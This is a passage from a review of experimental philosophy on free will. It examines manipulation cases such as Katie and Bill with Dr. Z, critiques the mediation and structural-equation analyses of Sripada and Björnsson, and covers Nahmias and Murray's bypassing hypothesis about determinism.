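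That could have skewed the results, because people's beliefs about the real world are related to their verdicts. In *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, Latham (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which 81.6% of participants thought our universe was not deterministic. They were unsure whether we would have free will if it turned out to be deterministic, while the minority who already believed in determinism said that we would. A check that kept more of this minority would therefore raise the ratings in the stories about everyone. But if many participants had answered from their real beliefs, those stories should have lost far more readers than the others. Slightly more of their readers stayed in the sample (142 against 131), so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

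A second limit is that nobody in the upbringing stories intends the outcome. Katie's elders made her selfish, but they did not raise her to kill Mr. Plum. Waller's rule requires such an intention, so it gives no reason to expect upbringing to excuse Katie more than natural law does. Latham and Tierney accept this in a note, but add that theories like Waller's are still incomplete because they leave out scope.

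In *Freedom, moral responsibility, and the failure of universal defeat*, Latham, Tierney and Varga (2023) used stories in which the manipulator intends a particular action and stories in which the manipulator does not. In both kinds of story, whether everyone was manipulated or only some people were affected judgments of free will and of responsibility, so the effect is not limited to cases where the manipulator has no particular action in mind. The manipulator's intention changed the size of this effect for free will, but not for responsibility. They conclude that people's judgments about freedom and responsibility can differ, though philosophers usually assume that the two go together.

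The story in which upbringing determines everyone is also fairly close to ordinary life, since many people already believe that we are all products of our upbringing and blame each other anyway. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thought it absurd to suppose that we would still be free if Martians were manipulating all of us. Latham and Tierney suggest that their results show it is not absurd. That goes too far, because being raised to look after oneself is very different from being controlled by Martians.

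Average responsibility ratings were above the midpoint in all four groups. The average free will rating when natural law determined Katie alone was the only average that did not differ reliably from the midpoint. The study therefore found a feature that makes people somewhat less willing to hold an agent responsible, but participants did not excuse her on balance in any of the cases. Latham and Tierney suggest that responsibility ratings may have fallen less than free will ratings because some participants were thinking of a milder sense of responsibility than basic desert.

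Patrick Todd argues that incompatibilists don't need manipulation to excuse someone fully. It is enough if manipulation *reduces* blame, provided that determinism reduces it too. De Marco and Cyr list several compatibilist replies, including Tierney's view that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces responsibility. The Katie study doesn't show whether it does, because it has no story about an ordinary Katie whose behaviour nothing determines, and none that leaves other people out. We therefore don't know whether being the exception lowers her rating or being like everyone else raises it.

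### Scope as a relevant fact

Latham and Tierney leave open in the experimental paper whether scope *should* affect our judgments. They take up the question in a philosophical companion piece, *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022), which builds on P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Our personal relationships depend on these attitudes. We can stop resenting one manipulated man without changing how we treat everyone else. But if determinism excused Plum, it would excuse everyone, and we would have to give up the attitudes altogether or at least change them greatly. Latham and Tierney conclude that our practice of blaming people can accommodate an excuse that applies to one person but not one that applies to everyone.

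In *Strawsonian Hard Determinism*, Hill (2024) replies that this confuses the truth of a judgment with the effects of believing it. Suppose someone will saw off your arm if you believe that sipping coffee from a red cup is morally the same as sipping it from a blue one. You would have an excellent reason not to believe it, but the two sips would still be morally the same. Likewise, it might be true that no one is responsible, even if believing it would be a disaster for us.

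Hill suggests that Latham and Tierney could fix their argument by saying that the disaster would befall the people in Plum's world, which would make it a real difference between the cases. He thinks this works against Pereboom, who wants us to accept that no one deserves blame and to revise our practices. But it fails if the people in Plum's world never come to believe that they lack responsibility, because they would go on resenting and forgiving one another and their relationships would survive. Strawson doubted that people could give up these attitudes, so on his view this is the more realistic version of the case.

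Hill's reply seems right, though limited. The bad consequences of accepting a belief are a poor guide to whether it is true, and a Strawsonian needs some further reason to think that an attitude we can't give up must be appropriate.

Latham's 2019 paper suggests a defence of scope that does not depend on such drawbacks. He thinks "free will" refers to whatever is common to most of the actions we ordinarily call free. If most people's actions are undetermined, being undetermined may be part of what freedom is, and then Katie would not be free if she were the only exception. If everyone's actions are determined, the actions we call free must have something else in common, such as being done for the agent's own reasons, and Katie's actions have that too. Bauer (2026), in *Hot Off The Press*, announced Latham's book *Indirect Freedom*, which develops this kind of view into a full theory. The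 theory fits the direction of the Katie results, but it fits Latham's earlier experiment less well. If the theory were right, most participants in that experiment should have said that we would be free in a deterministic world, but they were unsure.

### Scope as a sign that something is wrong with Katie

The stories differ in more than scope. Katie is "a normal woman" in the story where everyone is affected, and "essentially a normal woman, but unlike everyone else" in the story where only she is. Readers who learn that upbringing controls Katie but hardly matters for anyone else may well suspect a defect that the story doesn't mention. They would then be excusing Katie because they think she is damaged, as soft-line compatibilists would expect, and scope would matter only because it suggests damage.

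This would also explain why upbringing and natural law had much the same effect, since they make Katie equally odd. Latham and Tierney did not ask participants whether they thought anything was wrong with her. A new study could easily add that question, as well as a story in which doctors examine Katie and find her healthy. If the gap disappeared in that story, people would not have been responding to scope itself.

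### Scope as a source of distortion

People may instead judge Katie's freedom by comparing her with those around her, much as they call a man short if his friends are tall. Katie has the same abilities in both upbringing stories, but in one of them she alone is under an influence, so a middling rating may only mean that she is less free than the others. Such a comparison need not be a mistake. De Marco and Cyr describe a proposal by Montminy and Tinney that Plum deserves less blame in Case 1 because doing the right thing is harder for him than for a standard agent. If everyone is in Plum's position, he is the standard agent, and the proposal no longer reduces his blame.

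Incompatibilists can argue that the lower ratings are the accurate ones because the contrast with other people helps readers notice what determinism takes away. On this view, readers overlook the loss when everyone shares it.

Some evidence suggests that people resist a threat to everyone's responsibility. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, gave 106 students a passage arguing either that our universe is deterministic or that it is not, and then asked them all whether determinism is compatible with free will and moral responsibility. Of those who had read that our universe is deterministic, 44.4% said yes, compared with 21.2% of the others. The passage should not affect the answer, and Clark and colleagues think students changed their standards to protect moral responsibility. In another of their studies, people became less compatibilist after reading that moral responsibility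 could survive without free will, which would have made the threat less serious.

These studies did not vary how many people in a story were affected, and only 40.7% of the students who read the determinist passage passed a check on what determinism implies. Still, the same motive could easily raise Katie's ratings when everyone is like her, because the stories are about "our actions" and the reader is one of the people at risk. Strawson describes much the same reluctance to give up on responsibility as Clark and colleagues do, but he treats it as part of what responsibility rests on, while they treat it as a bias.

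This disagreement matters for Latham and Tierney's argument. They say they need to show only that being determined does not fully explain the intuition about Plum, not that scope is a good reason for judging people differently. Showing this does weaken Pereboom's explanation of the intuition. But if people protect Katie only because they want to protect themselves, Pereboom can say that we should trust their verdict on the lone agent instead.

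Setting the story in a distant universe would help to test why readers judge the two Katies differently. Readers would have less at stake, so the gap in their judgments should shrink if it comes from a self-protective motive, but not if it comes from a suspicion that the lone Katie is damaged. Varying the number of people affected would also help. Latham and Tierney expect people to treat a cause that affects 99.9% of agents as if it affected all of them, but they have no firm view about a world where half the population is manipulated. Judgments about a group that shares an unusual origin, such as trained AI systems among humans, would depend on how people respond to these intermediate cases, which have not been tested.

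## Statistical analyses of why manipulation lowers responsibility

Unlike Latham and Tierney, Sripada asked whether readers saw anything wrong with the manipulated agent. In his story, Dr. Z raises a man named Bill to want Mrs. White dead. Participants rated how free Bill was, how badly informed he was, and whether the killing reflected who he really was. If people excuse a manipulated man because they picture him as damaged, those who picture more damage should excuse him more. Sripada found this pattern and took it as strong support for compatibilism. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, changed a few of the questions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both used mediation analysis, and their disagreement is largely about what that method can establish.

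### How mediation analysis works

In an invented example, two hundred people read about Nora, a clerk who steals from her employer. Half read that a hypnotist secretly gave her the wish to steal, and half read that she has always had it. Everyone then rates, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether Nora stole of her own free will and whether the theft fails to reflect who she is deep down. The second rating is a way to measure deep self discordance. The average free will rating is 6 without the hypnotist and 4 with him, so his total effect on that rating is −2. The average discordance rating is 2 without him and 5 with him.

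Mediation analysis splits the −2 into two parts. The indirect effect goes from the hypnotist to discordance, and then from discordance to free will. The first step is the rise in discordance, which is +3. To find the second step, we compare people who read the same version. Suppose that those who rate discordance one point higher rate free will half a point lower, on average. The second step is then −0.5, and the indirect effect is the product of the two steps. The direct effect is whatever remains:

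total effect (−2) = direct effect (−0.5) + indirect effect (3 × −0.5 = −1.5)

A researcher would report that discordance mediates 75% of the hypnotist's effect. The remaining 25% is called the "direct" effect. That name is slightly misleading, because this part includes every way the hypnotist affects judgments of free will other than through the measured judgment of discordance, even ways that nobody thought of.

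But perhaps people think in the opposite order. They first decide that Nora isn't free, and then infer that she can't really have wanted to steal. If the two ratings are equally spread out among readers of the same version, those who rate free will one point lower will also rate discordance half a point higher. On this analysis, the hypnotist lowers free will by 2 points, which raises discordance by 1 point, and he also raises discordance directly by 2 points. This gives the same averages and the same correlation, so no test of fit on these ratings can distinguish the two analyses. Or perhaps neither judgment influences the other, and some readers are more lenient than others, so they give lower ratings for free will and higher ones for discordance.

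Running a mediation analysis in both directions and keeping the one with the larger indirect effect can select the wrong model. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) stipulate a true model with an indirect effect of only 0.04, then reverse the arrow between the mediator and the outcome. The resulting false model fits the same correlations perfectly and has an indirect effect of 0.65.

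Random assignment rules out most alternative causal structures, but it doesn't establish how the mediator and the outcome are related. Cintron and Thoemmes count 109 causal structures that could connect three correlated variables if hidden common causes are possible. Randomising the first variable rules out 104 of them. The other five differ only in the relationship between the mediator and the outcome. Either could influence the other, with or without a hidden common cause, or a hidden common cause could be the only link between them.

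Hidden common causes also distort the direct effect, as Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues explain in *That's a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*. To estimate it, the analysis in effect compares people who gave the same discordance rating after reading different versions. In Nora's case, someone who reads about the hypnotist and still rates discordance low is probably a harsh judge by temperament, while someone who gives the same rating without the hypnotist need not be. The analysis therefore compares harsh readers of one version with more lenient readers of the other. This hides some of the difference the hypnotist makes, so the direct effect looks smaller than it is and the indirect effect looks larger.

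To interpret the split, we therefore have to assume that the mediator influences the outcome and not the reverse, and that nothing unmeasured influences both.

Structural equation modelling is a more elaborate form of the same analysis. It can include several mediators at once, and it treats a group of similar ratings as signs of one underlying judgment, which reduces the noise in individual answers. It also tests how well a network of arrows reproduces the correlations in the data. This test is informative only if the network leaves some arrows out, because a network with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data perfectly. Leaving arrows out implies that certain ratings are unrelated once others are held constant, which the data can contradict.

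### Bill and Dr. Z

All 240 participants in Sripada's first study also learned that Dr. Z had already raised five other children to kill people he hated, and had succeeded every time. 91% of those who read that Bill grew up without Dr. Z's influence agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr. Z had raised him.

Participants also rated six statements about damage to Bill, three on corrupted information and three on deep self discordance. The table gives the average ratings, converted so that 7 means strong agreement. The last column is from the second study, in which Bill was again manipulated but the story stressed how normal he was.

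| Statement | Not manipulated | Manipulated | Manipulated, described as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill killed of his own free will | 6.40 | 3.91 | 4.97 |
| He was in control of whether he killed | 6.18 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
| He is morally responsible | 6.51 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| He acted on false information and could not learn the truth | 2.40 | 5.20 | 3.67 |
| No one taught him why actions are right or wrong | 2.72 | 4.62 | 2.88 |
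| His upbringing hid non-violent alternatives from him | 2.57 | 4.92 | 3.58 |
| The killing does not reflect who he is deep down | 1.93 | 3.57 | 3.37 |
| The real Bill did not want to kill, and did so only because Dr. Z wanted it | 1.52 | 4.28 | 3.72 |
| Dr. Z constrained him to act against what he wants deep down | 1.68 | 4.23 | 3.93 |

People who thought Bill was damaged also tended to think he was unfree. The correlations between judgments of free will and the six statements about damage ranged from −0.44 to −0.65. Taken one at a time, these statements accounted for 10% to 45% of the effect of manipulation on judgments of free will, and only the result for the statement about non-violent alternatives was not statistically significant.

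Sripada then built a structural equation model in which manipulation could lower judgments of freedom directly or through two indirect paths, corrupted information and deep self discordance. The indirect paths carried 82% of the effect, and the direct path was not significant. He concluded that manipulation had no significant influence on judgments of freedom apart from making people think that Bill was damaged. But the nonsignificant result does not rule out a direct effect, and the direct path carried the remaining 18%.

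Some participants may have misunderstood the kind of manipulation that philosophers have in mind, which is supposed to leave its victim psychologically normal. A second study therefore gave 120 people the manipulated version with an extra paragraph. It explained that Bill had learned the difference between right and wrong and that his own core values permitted the killing. It added that nobody had simply lied to him about Mrs. White, and that he was not a robot or acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will, significantly more than the 36% in the first study but significantly fewer than the 91% who said the same of the unmanipulated Bill. Responses to the three statements about deep self discordance together accounted for 90% of the remaining gap in judgments of free will.

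This is better evidence than the first study in one respect, because Sripada changed what people believed about Bill instead of only measuring it. But he compared the new participants with those from the first study, so he did not randomly assign people to read the story with or without the paragraph. The paragraph also changed beliefs about Bill's information much more than beliefs about his deep self. The average rating across three statements fell by about 1.5 points for corrupted information but only about 0.4 for deep self discordance, and only one of the discordance statements changed significantly. If either judgment explains why the new readers found Bill freer, it is more likely the one about information.

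Sripada argues from the two studies that if people call Bill unfree only when they think he lacks the psychological capacities compatibilists care about, then manipulation cases show that ordinary people share the compatibilist's standards.

Sripada considers two replies an incompatibilist might make. The first is that the participants were too unsophisticated to imagine the case properly. Sripada points out that only about 30% of participants in the second study agreed with the statements about damage, so most could imagine a manipulated man with a healthy mind. The less damage people saw, the freer they tended to think Bill was. The second reply is that the manipulation argument doesn't depend on intuitions, because general arguments already show that Bill is unfree. But those arguments apply equally to people nobody has manipulated, so the story of Dr. Z would then add nothing.

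### Whether Bill is the right case

Gorin (2013), in *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?*, objects that these data can't settle the dispute because Bill's case is unlike the ones incompatibilists use. Bill's action is never described as determined. Participants also thought that he failed some of the compatibilist's conditions for responsibility, whereas the manipulated agents in incompatibilists' cases are supposed to meet all of them. In the 2001 version of Pereboom's Case 1, the neuroscientists supply all of Plum's values, so he has no older values for the killing to conflict with. The same is true of agents in creation cases.

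Björnsson thinks the first problem is real but probably not serious. Dr. Z's five earlier successes suggest that Bill was very likely to kill. Someone who thinks that being determined removes responsibility should also think that manipulation reduces it when it makes the killing nearly certain, so a direct effect of manipulation should have appeared. He also notes that people saw a conflict between the killing and Bill's deep self, even though the story says that Bill reflects on the killing and wholeheartedly endorses it. They might see such a conflict in Pereboom's case too, whatever the text says.

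That answer reasonably defends the method, but it weakens Sripada's conclusion. On Frankfurt's theory, a man who wholeheartedly endorses his desire to kill acts on a will that is fully his own. Participants who think that, deep down, Bill does not want to kill must therefore be using a different idea of the self. Even if deep self discordance explained the whole effect, that would not show that ordinary people accept Frankfurt's conditions for freedom.

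Gorin's point about determinism also limits what a positive result could show. Even if people excuse Bill only because they think he is damaged, they might still excuse an undamaged man if the story made clear that he could not have turned out differently. Sripada's participants never had to consider this.

### Taking Dr. Z out of the questions

Björnsson mainly objects to the wording of two of the deep self statements. One was that Bill killed *only because* Dr. Z wanted him to, and the other was that Dr. Z *constrained* him. Someone might agree with these because she thinks Dr. Z's plan fully explains the killing, which is the incompatibilist's reason for excusing Bill. But her answer would count as evidence for compatibilism.

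Two of the three deep self statements mention Dr. Z. He never carries out his plan in the unmanipulated version, so anyone who understood that version had to reject both statements. Their ratings therefore partly depend on which version people read, and ratings like this will seem to mediate almost any effect of the story. When each statement was analyzed separately, these two accounted for more of the effect than any others (45% and 33%). The third deep self statement, which does not mention Dr. Z, accounted for 17%.

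Björnsson kept the story but removed Dr. Z from both statements. The new versions were that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs. White, and that in killing her he did not do what he wanted to do, deep down. Björnsson also replaced the statement that Bill was in control with one that Bill deserves to be punished, which is closer to the basic desert that Pereboom is concerned with. An incompatibilist could agree that Bill had control, since in one sense even a thermostat controls the temperature.

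Finally, he added a statement that the killing was "ultimately explained by factors outside his control", which was meant to express the incompatibilist's worry about ultimate sources.

Of the 361 people he recruited, 301 correctly answered two questions about the story and stayed in the analysis. On average, they did not think that the killing conflicted with Bill's deep self, even when Dr. Z had raised him:

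| Average rating (7 = strongly agree) | Not manipulated | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Free, responsible and deserving of punishment | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Corrupted information | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Deep self discordance | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Factors outside Bill's control explain the killing | 2.1 | 4.9 |

Björnsson first repeated Sripada's analysis, with corrupted information and deep self discordance as the only mediators. Both still explained part of the effect, but the direct effect of manipulation was now highly significant and made up 43% of the total effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 56%). Manipulation apparently lowers judgments of freedom and responsibility in some way that these two kinds of damage don't capture.

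However, this 43% is not directly comparable with Sripada's 18%. Sripada's model corrected for noise in individual answers, whereas Björnsson used simple averages, and noise in a mediator makes part of its effect look direct. Using simple averages on Sripada's published data raises his direct share from 18% to about 30%, and applying a standard noise correction to Björnsson's published correlations lowers his from 43% to about 32%. With the same method for both studies, Björnsson's direct share is 13 or 14 points higher than Sripada's, only about half of the apparent difference. The new questions seem to matter, but so does the choice of method. With either method, more than half of the effect in Björnsson's study, too, ran through damage.

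One of the two questions used to exclude people asked whether Bill had thought clearly about his desires and values. Björnsson excluded the 41 people who said no, but reports that including them made no meaningful difference to his results. This check was needed because, although the story says that Bill thought clearly, these people may have meant that nobody brought up by Dr. Z could. If so, they believed in the damage that Sripada had in mind, and excluding them could have made damage look less important.

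### Which judgment comes first

Judgments of deep self discordance may result from excusing Bill rather than lead people to excuse him. Most people want many conflicting things, and it is unclear which of them someone "really" wants. A person inclined to blame Bill may see the hatred as the real Bill, while a person inclined to excuse him may see it as foreign. We can't tell from the order of the questions which judgment came first, because both researchers randomised that order.

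Björnsson therefore compared many possible networks of arrows. As with Nora, two networks that imply the same correlations fit the data equally well. But his data contain ten judgments, so many plausible networks leave out some of the arrows, and these can imply different correlations. He scored the networks by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of how well a model fits the data with a penalty for every extra arrow. Lower scores are better.

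The best model scored −137.6, and the best model in which deep self discordance influences judgments of freedom, rather than the reverse, scored −128.2 (lower scores are better). If the two models were equally likely to begin with, this difference makes the first more than 100 times as likely as the second. On Björnsson's account, people decide on other grounds whether Bill is free and responsible, and their decision affects what they say about his deep self.

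The statement about outside control had more influence. Models in which it directly affected judgments of freedom, responsibility or desert did far better than models in which it did not (odds of roughly 4,000 to 1). There was also some evidence that it affected judgments about the deep self (about 14 to 1). In the two models that Björnsson examined most closely, 71% to 74% of the effect on moral responsibility did not run through either kind of damage. He therefore claims that most of the effect has nothing to do with damage, which is a stronger claim than the 43% figure supports.

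He suggests that ordinary people don't think of the deep self as philosophers do. Philosophers such as Frankfurt take it to be a privileged part of a person's psychology, for instance the desires the person wants to act on. For ordinary people, whether a desire belongs to the deep self may also depend on where it came from. On this view, someone who says that Bill did not truly want to kill may mean that the desire really belonged to Dr. Z.

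These odds are less decisive than they look, because they compare the best models that a search program found, and those models were all linear and excluded hidden common causes. If some readers are simply more lenient than others, their leniency is a hidden common cause. Björnsson also ran a similar search on Sripada's published data. Models that put deep self discordance before judgments of freedom did considerably better, as Sripada would expect. But models with a significant direct effect of manipulation did much better than models without one, which counts against Sripada's main claim. Björnsson distrusts these results because they rely on the two statements that mention Dr. Z. That is fair, but it leaves him with only one study as evidence for the reversed order.

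Researchers had already argued about this way of testing models. Sripada had used judgments about the deep self to explain when people call an action intentional. Rose, Livengood and colleagues (2012), in *Deep trouble for the deep self*, rejected that account, partly because of a comparison of BIC scores. *A reply to Rose, Livengood, Sytsma, and Machery* defends the usual practice of testing a model based on strong theoretical expectations. Such a model can pass its test even when an untested rival fits the data better, but a search through a huge number of models may find one that fits the accidents of a particular sample. Later analyses also reversed the proposed causal direction in mediation studies of determinism, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to Sripada's questions.

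A better experiment would vary the deep self directly. Half of the readers of each version could learn that Bill has been cruel since infancy, before Dr. Z or anyone else could influence him, and the other half that he was a gentle child who still has nightmares about violence. If deep self discordance matters, manipulation should excuse the gentle Bill much more than the cruel one. Rohrer and colleagues note that even randomising the mediator doesn't identify an indirect effect without further assumptions. But this experiment would show whether a conflict with the deep self lowers judgments of freedom, which neither study has established.

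### Compatibilist replies to the new results

The statement that factors outside Bill's control explain the killing has both an incompatibilist and a compatibilist reading. If manipulation lowers responsibility judgments because people believe this statement, that seems to be what incompatibilists have always claimed. But lies and a childhood without moral guidance are outside a child's control too, so someone who excuses Bill because of them could also agree with the statement. In fact, agreement correlated more strongly with corrupted information (0.72) than with judgments of freedom and responsibility (−0.68). Björnsson grants that "control" is ambiguous, but says that this hardly matters because Dr. Z's actions were outside Bill's control in every sense.

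The ratings of the unmanipulated Bill suggest that it does matter. His hatred of Mrs. White arose "completely by chance", so he didn't choose it any more than the manipulated Bill did. If participants had applied the incompatibilist's demand that an agent be the ultimate source of his actions, many of them should have agreed that factors outside his control explained the killing. Instead, their average agreement was 2.1. An incompatibilist can reply that people assumed the unmanipulated Bill could still have decided not to kill, or that they overlooked causes the story did not emphasise. Either is possible, but then responses to the statement do not show that people object to outside causes as such.

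The causal order in Björnsson's best model is also a problem for the incompatibilist reading. In that model, people first judge that Bill did not act of his own free will, and this makes them more likely to say that factors outside his control explain the killing. The belief about outside factors would then explain why they hold him less responsible, but not why they think he is unfree. However, a model with these two judgments in the reverse order did almost as well, with odds of less than 2 to 1 against it, so the data don't settle which comes first.

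A compatibilist can also point out that the direct effect includes the influence of any factor the studies did not measure. Participants may have excused Bill because another person planned the murder, or because his values did not develop through his own reasoning, without thinking that he was misinformed or acting against his real self. Neither Sripada nor Björnsson asked about these possibilities. Murray and Lombrozo's results make the second one plausible, since bypassing the agent's reasoning had the largest effect in their experiments.

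Björnsson replies that bypassing and outside planning may seem to excuse people only because they make us doubt that the agent is the ultimate source of his action. Another of his experiments, with 416 participants, gives this some support. In the story, an infection slowly made a man more egoistic without damaging his capacity to reason, and readers were prompted to see that his behaviour depended on it. The infection lowered judgments of free will and responsibility as much as indoctrination did, unlike the tumour in Feltz's study. It therefore seems that these judgments can fall even when nobody planned the crime. But bypassing could still explain the result, because the infection, like indoctrination, changed the man's values without him reasoning his way to the new ones.

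Finally, participants still held the manipulated Bill largely responsible. Their ratings of his freedom, responsibility and deserved punishment averaged 5.1 out of 7, higher than in Sripada's first study. Björnsson suggests that the question about clear thinking, which people answered just after reading the story, drew attention to Bill's sound mind, much as Sripada's extra paragraph did. He also excluded people who answered the question incorrectly, and those people tended to rate Bill as less free.

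Björnsson thinks that looking only at the average misses a large change. Participants rated whether Bill was free, responsible and deserving of punishment. The share whose average answer was at least "agree", and not just "somewhat agree", fell from 92% to 36%. The share who strongly agreed with all three statements fell from 51% to 7%. (The 36% in Sripada's study is a different measure, the share who agreed even slightly that Bill acted of his own free will.)

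He adds that participants may not have thought that Dr. Z fully determined what Bill did, since they only leaned towards saying that outside factors explained it. Some may also have had a milder kind of responsibility in mind, or thought that Bill should be punished to protect other people. These are fair points, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that a fully determined Bill would seem blameless. Feltz's manipulation stories were explicitly deterministic, and the two most like Bill's averaged 4.28 and 4.91 for free will, lower than 5.1 but still above the midpoint. These results fit Todd's version of the manipulation argument, which needs only a reduction in blame, better than Pereboom's.

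## Determined agents and the bypassing hypothesis

Bill's story doesn't mention determinism, and Dr. Z's involvement makes it hard to tell what people would say about determinism alone. To find out, researchers leave out the manipulator, describe a world in which earlier events fix every decision, and ask whether the people in that world are responsible. Pereboom's Case 4 is a story of this kind. The first experiments seemed to contradict each other, and Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias tried to resolve the conflict by arguing that many participants had misunderstood determinism.

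### Two sets of results

Incompatibilist philosophers often claim that ordinary people share their view. Robert Kane, for example, wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists". In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006) tested this claim. They think incompatibilists need popular support more than compatibilists do, because incompatibilism requires that some human decisions be undetermined for anyone to be free, and a theory with extra requirements needs extra reasons in its favour.

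Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues surveyed Florida State University students who had never taken a college philosophy course. In one story, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature and the complete state of the world to predict, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on a certain day, and he does. In other versions he saves a child or goes jogging. In a second story, Jill steals a necklace every time her universe replays itself. In a third, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Fred grows up in a selfish family and his identical twin, Barney, in a kind one. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000. After thinking it over, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it.

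| Action | Said the agent acted of his or her own free will | Said the agent was morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | – |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

The stories avoid the word "determinism" because many people in earlier surveys had taken it to mean the opposite of free will. But the stories may also make determinism look harmless. The supercomputer story stresses that Jeremy's action is predictable, and we can often predict what a friend will do and still think she is free.

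Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, used a more explicit description. Students at the University of Utah read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including John's decision to have French fries, so given the past, he had to decide as he did. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but given the same past, she could have decided on something else. Over 90% of the students thought that our own universe is more like B.

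Nichols and Knobe then asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They asked others about a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside, so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

The two answers conflict, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, neither can the arsonist. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out a conflict of this kind to 19 students and asked which judgment they would keep, 10 kept the general one and 9 kept the one about a killer. Björnsson's *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* repeated the comparison with ratings from 1 to 6. The averages were 2.37 for the general question and 3.58 for the arsonist, but the answers were widely spread, which suggests that people weren't all applying a simple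 rule.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was the cause. They favour the explanation that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but that a horrible crime makes them too angry to apply it. They tested the role of emotion by comparing two crimes. In Universe A, 64% said that a serial rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% said so of a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe B, the figures were 95% and 89%.

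This explanation has not held up well. Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* describes his meta-analysis with Feltz of all known attempts to repeat the comparison. The real difference between upsetting and mild crimes was very small, far too small to explain the gap between the general question and the arsonist. Cova and other colleagues also tested patients with a form of dementia that weakens emotional reactions. Like healthy participants, these patients gave mostly compatibilist answers about concrete cases. Anger is also unlikely to explain why people said that Jeremy goes jogging of his own free will. But the gap between the general question and the arsonist has reappeared in several countries, so it needs another explanation.

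### The bypassing hypothesis

Nahmias draws on an experiment about the Ertans, who live on a planet much like ours. In one version, psychologists have discovered that an Ertan's thoughts, desires and plans completely cause her decisions, and that earlier events completely cause those thoughts, desires and plans. In the other, neuroscientists have discovered the same about processes in her brain. The Ertans' decisions are equally determined in both versions, yet 72% of participants said that Ertans could act of their own free will in the psychological version and only 18% said so in the neurological one. Nahmias thinks that readers of the neurological version imagined that brain processes caused the decisions and that the Ertans' thoughts and desires had no influence.

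Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, extended this idea to Universe A. According to their bypassing hypothesis, people deny responsibility under determinism mainly because they think determinism prevents beliefs, desires and decisions from affecting what people do. Compatibilists would also say that nobody is responsible in such a world. People who deny responsibility for this reason therefore agree with compatibilists about what responsibility requires, and are mistaken only about what determinism implies.

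Andow and Cova (2015), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, doubt that participants are mistaken when they imagine that mental states in Universe A have no effect on what people do, since the description does not rule this out. The researchers would then be mistaken in counting these participants as incompatibilists.

Murray and Nahmias tested the hypothesis with four texts. Two were about Universe A, one with the general question and one with the arsonist, and two were about a universe that replays itself, one with a general question and one with Jill's theft. Each participant read one text and rated seven statements from 1 to 6. Three statements were about free will, moral responsibility and whether people deserve blame. The other four measured whether participants thought mental states were bypassed. According to three of these, what a person decides, wants or believes has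 "no effect" on what the person is caused to do, and according to the fourth, people have no control over what they do.

The more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less free and responsible they thought the agents were, with a correlation of −0.73. Murray and Nahmias also ran a mediation analysis on the two general questions. The descriptions of Universe A and the replaying universe led to different judgments of responsibility, and the bypassing ratings accounted for most of the difference.

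In a second study they added a clarification that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. Bypassing ratings fell and responsibility ratings generally rose, as the hypothesis predicts. But Rose and Nichols point out in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that the share of people who made bypassing judgments in Universe A fell only from 66% to 49%, so about half still agreed that mental states have no effect, even though they had just read the clarification.

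Murray and Nahmias suggest that these people couldn't reconcile the clarification with the rest of the description, which easily gives the impression of bypassing. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, rejects the idea of rewording the description until that impression disappears, and treats the answers that persisted despite the clarification as an interesting discovery. These answers may show that people reject the clarification, or that they don't understand the bypassing statements as the researchers do.

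### Reversing the arrow

A strong correlation doesn't show which judgment comes first. People may think that under determinism their thoughts have no effect on what they do, and conclude that nobody is responsible. Or they may first conclude that determinism removes free will, and then agree with statements that make deciding sound pointless. Murray and Nahmias's analysis assumed the first order. They later reversed the order using the same data, and told Rose and Nichols that the reversed analysis also worked.

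Rose and Nichols tried to settle the question with a new study of 60 people, who all read about both universes and then answered questions about either A or B. This comparison is better suited to testing the bypassing hypothesis than Murray and Nahmias's comparison of two descriptions of determinism. Theirs can help explain why one description leads more people to deny responsibility than the other, but not why determinism leads people to deny it in the first place.

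Rose and Nichols compared two causal chains:

- determinism → bypassing → responsibility
- determinism → responsibility → bypassing

Unlike the two analyses of Nora's case, each of these chains omits one arrow, so the data can contradict it. If the first chain is right, and people deny responsibility only because they think mental states are idle, then people who give the same bypassing rating should give similar responsibility ratings whichever universe they were asked about. The data clearly contradicted this (p = .001). If the second chain is right, people who give the same responsibility rating should give similar bypassing ratings whichever universe they were asked about, and the data were consistent with this (p = .34). When Rose and Nichols analysed free will separately, in the best model determinism lowered judgments of free will, which then affected judgments of responsibility and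 bypassing.

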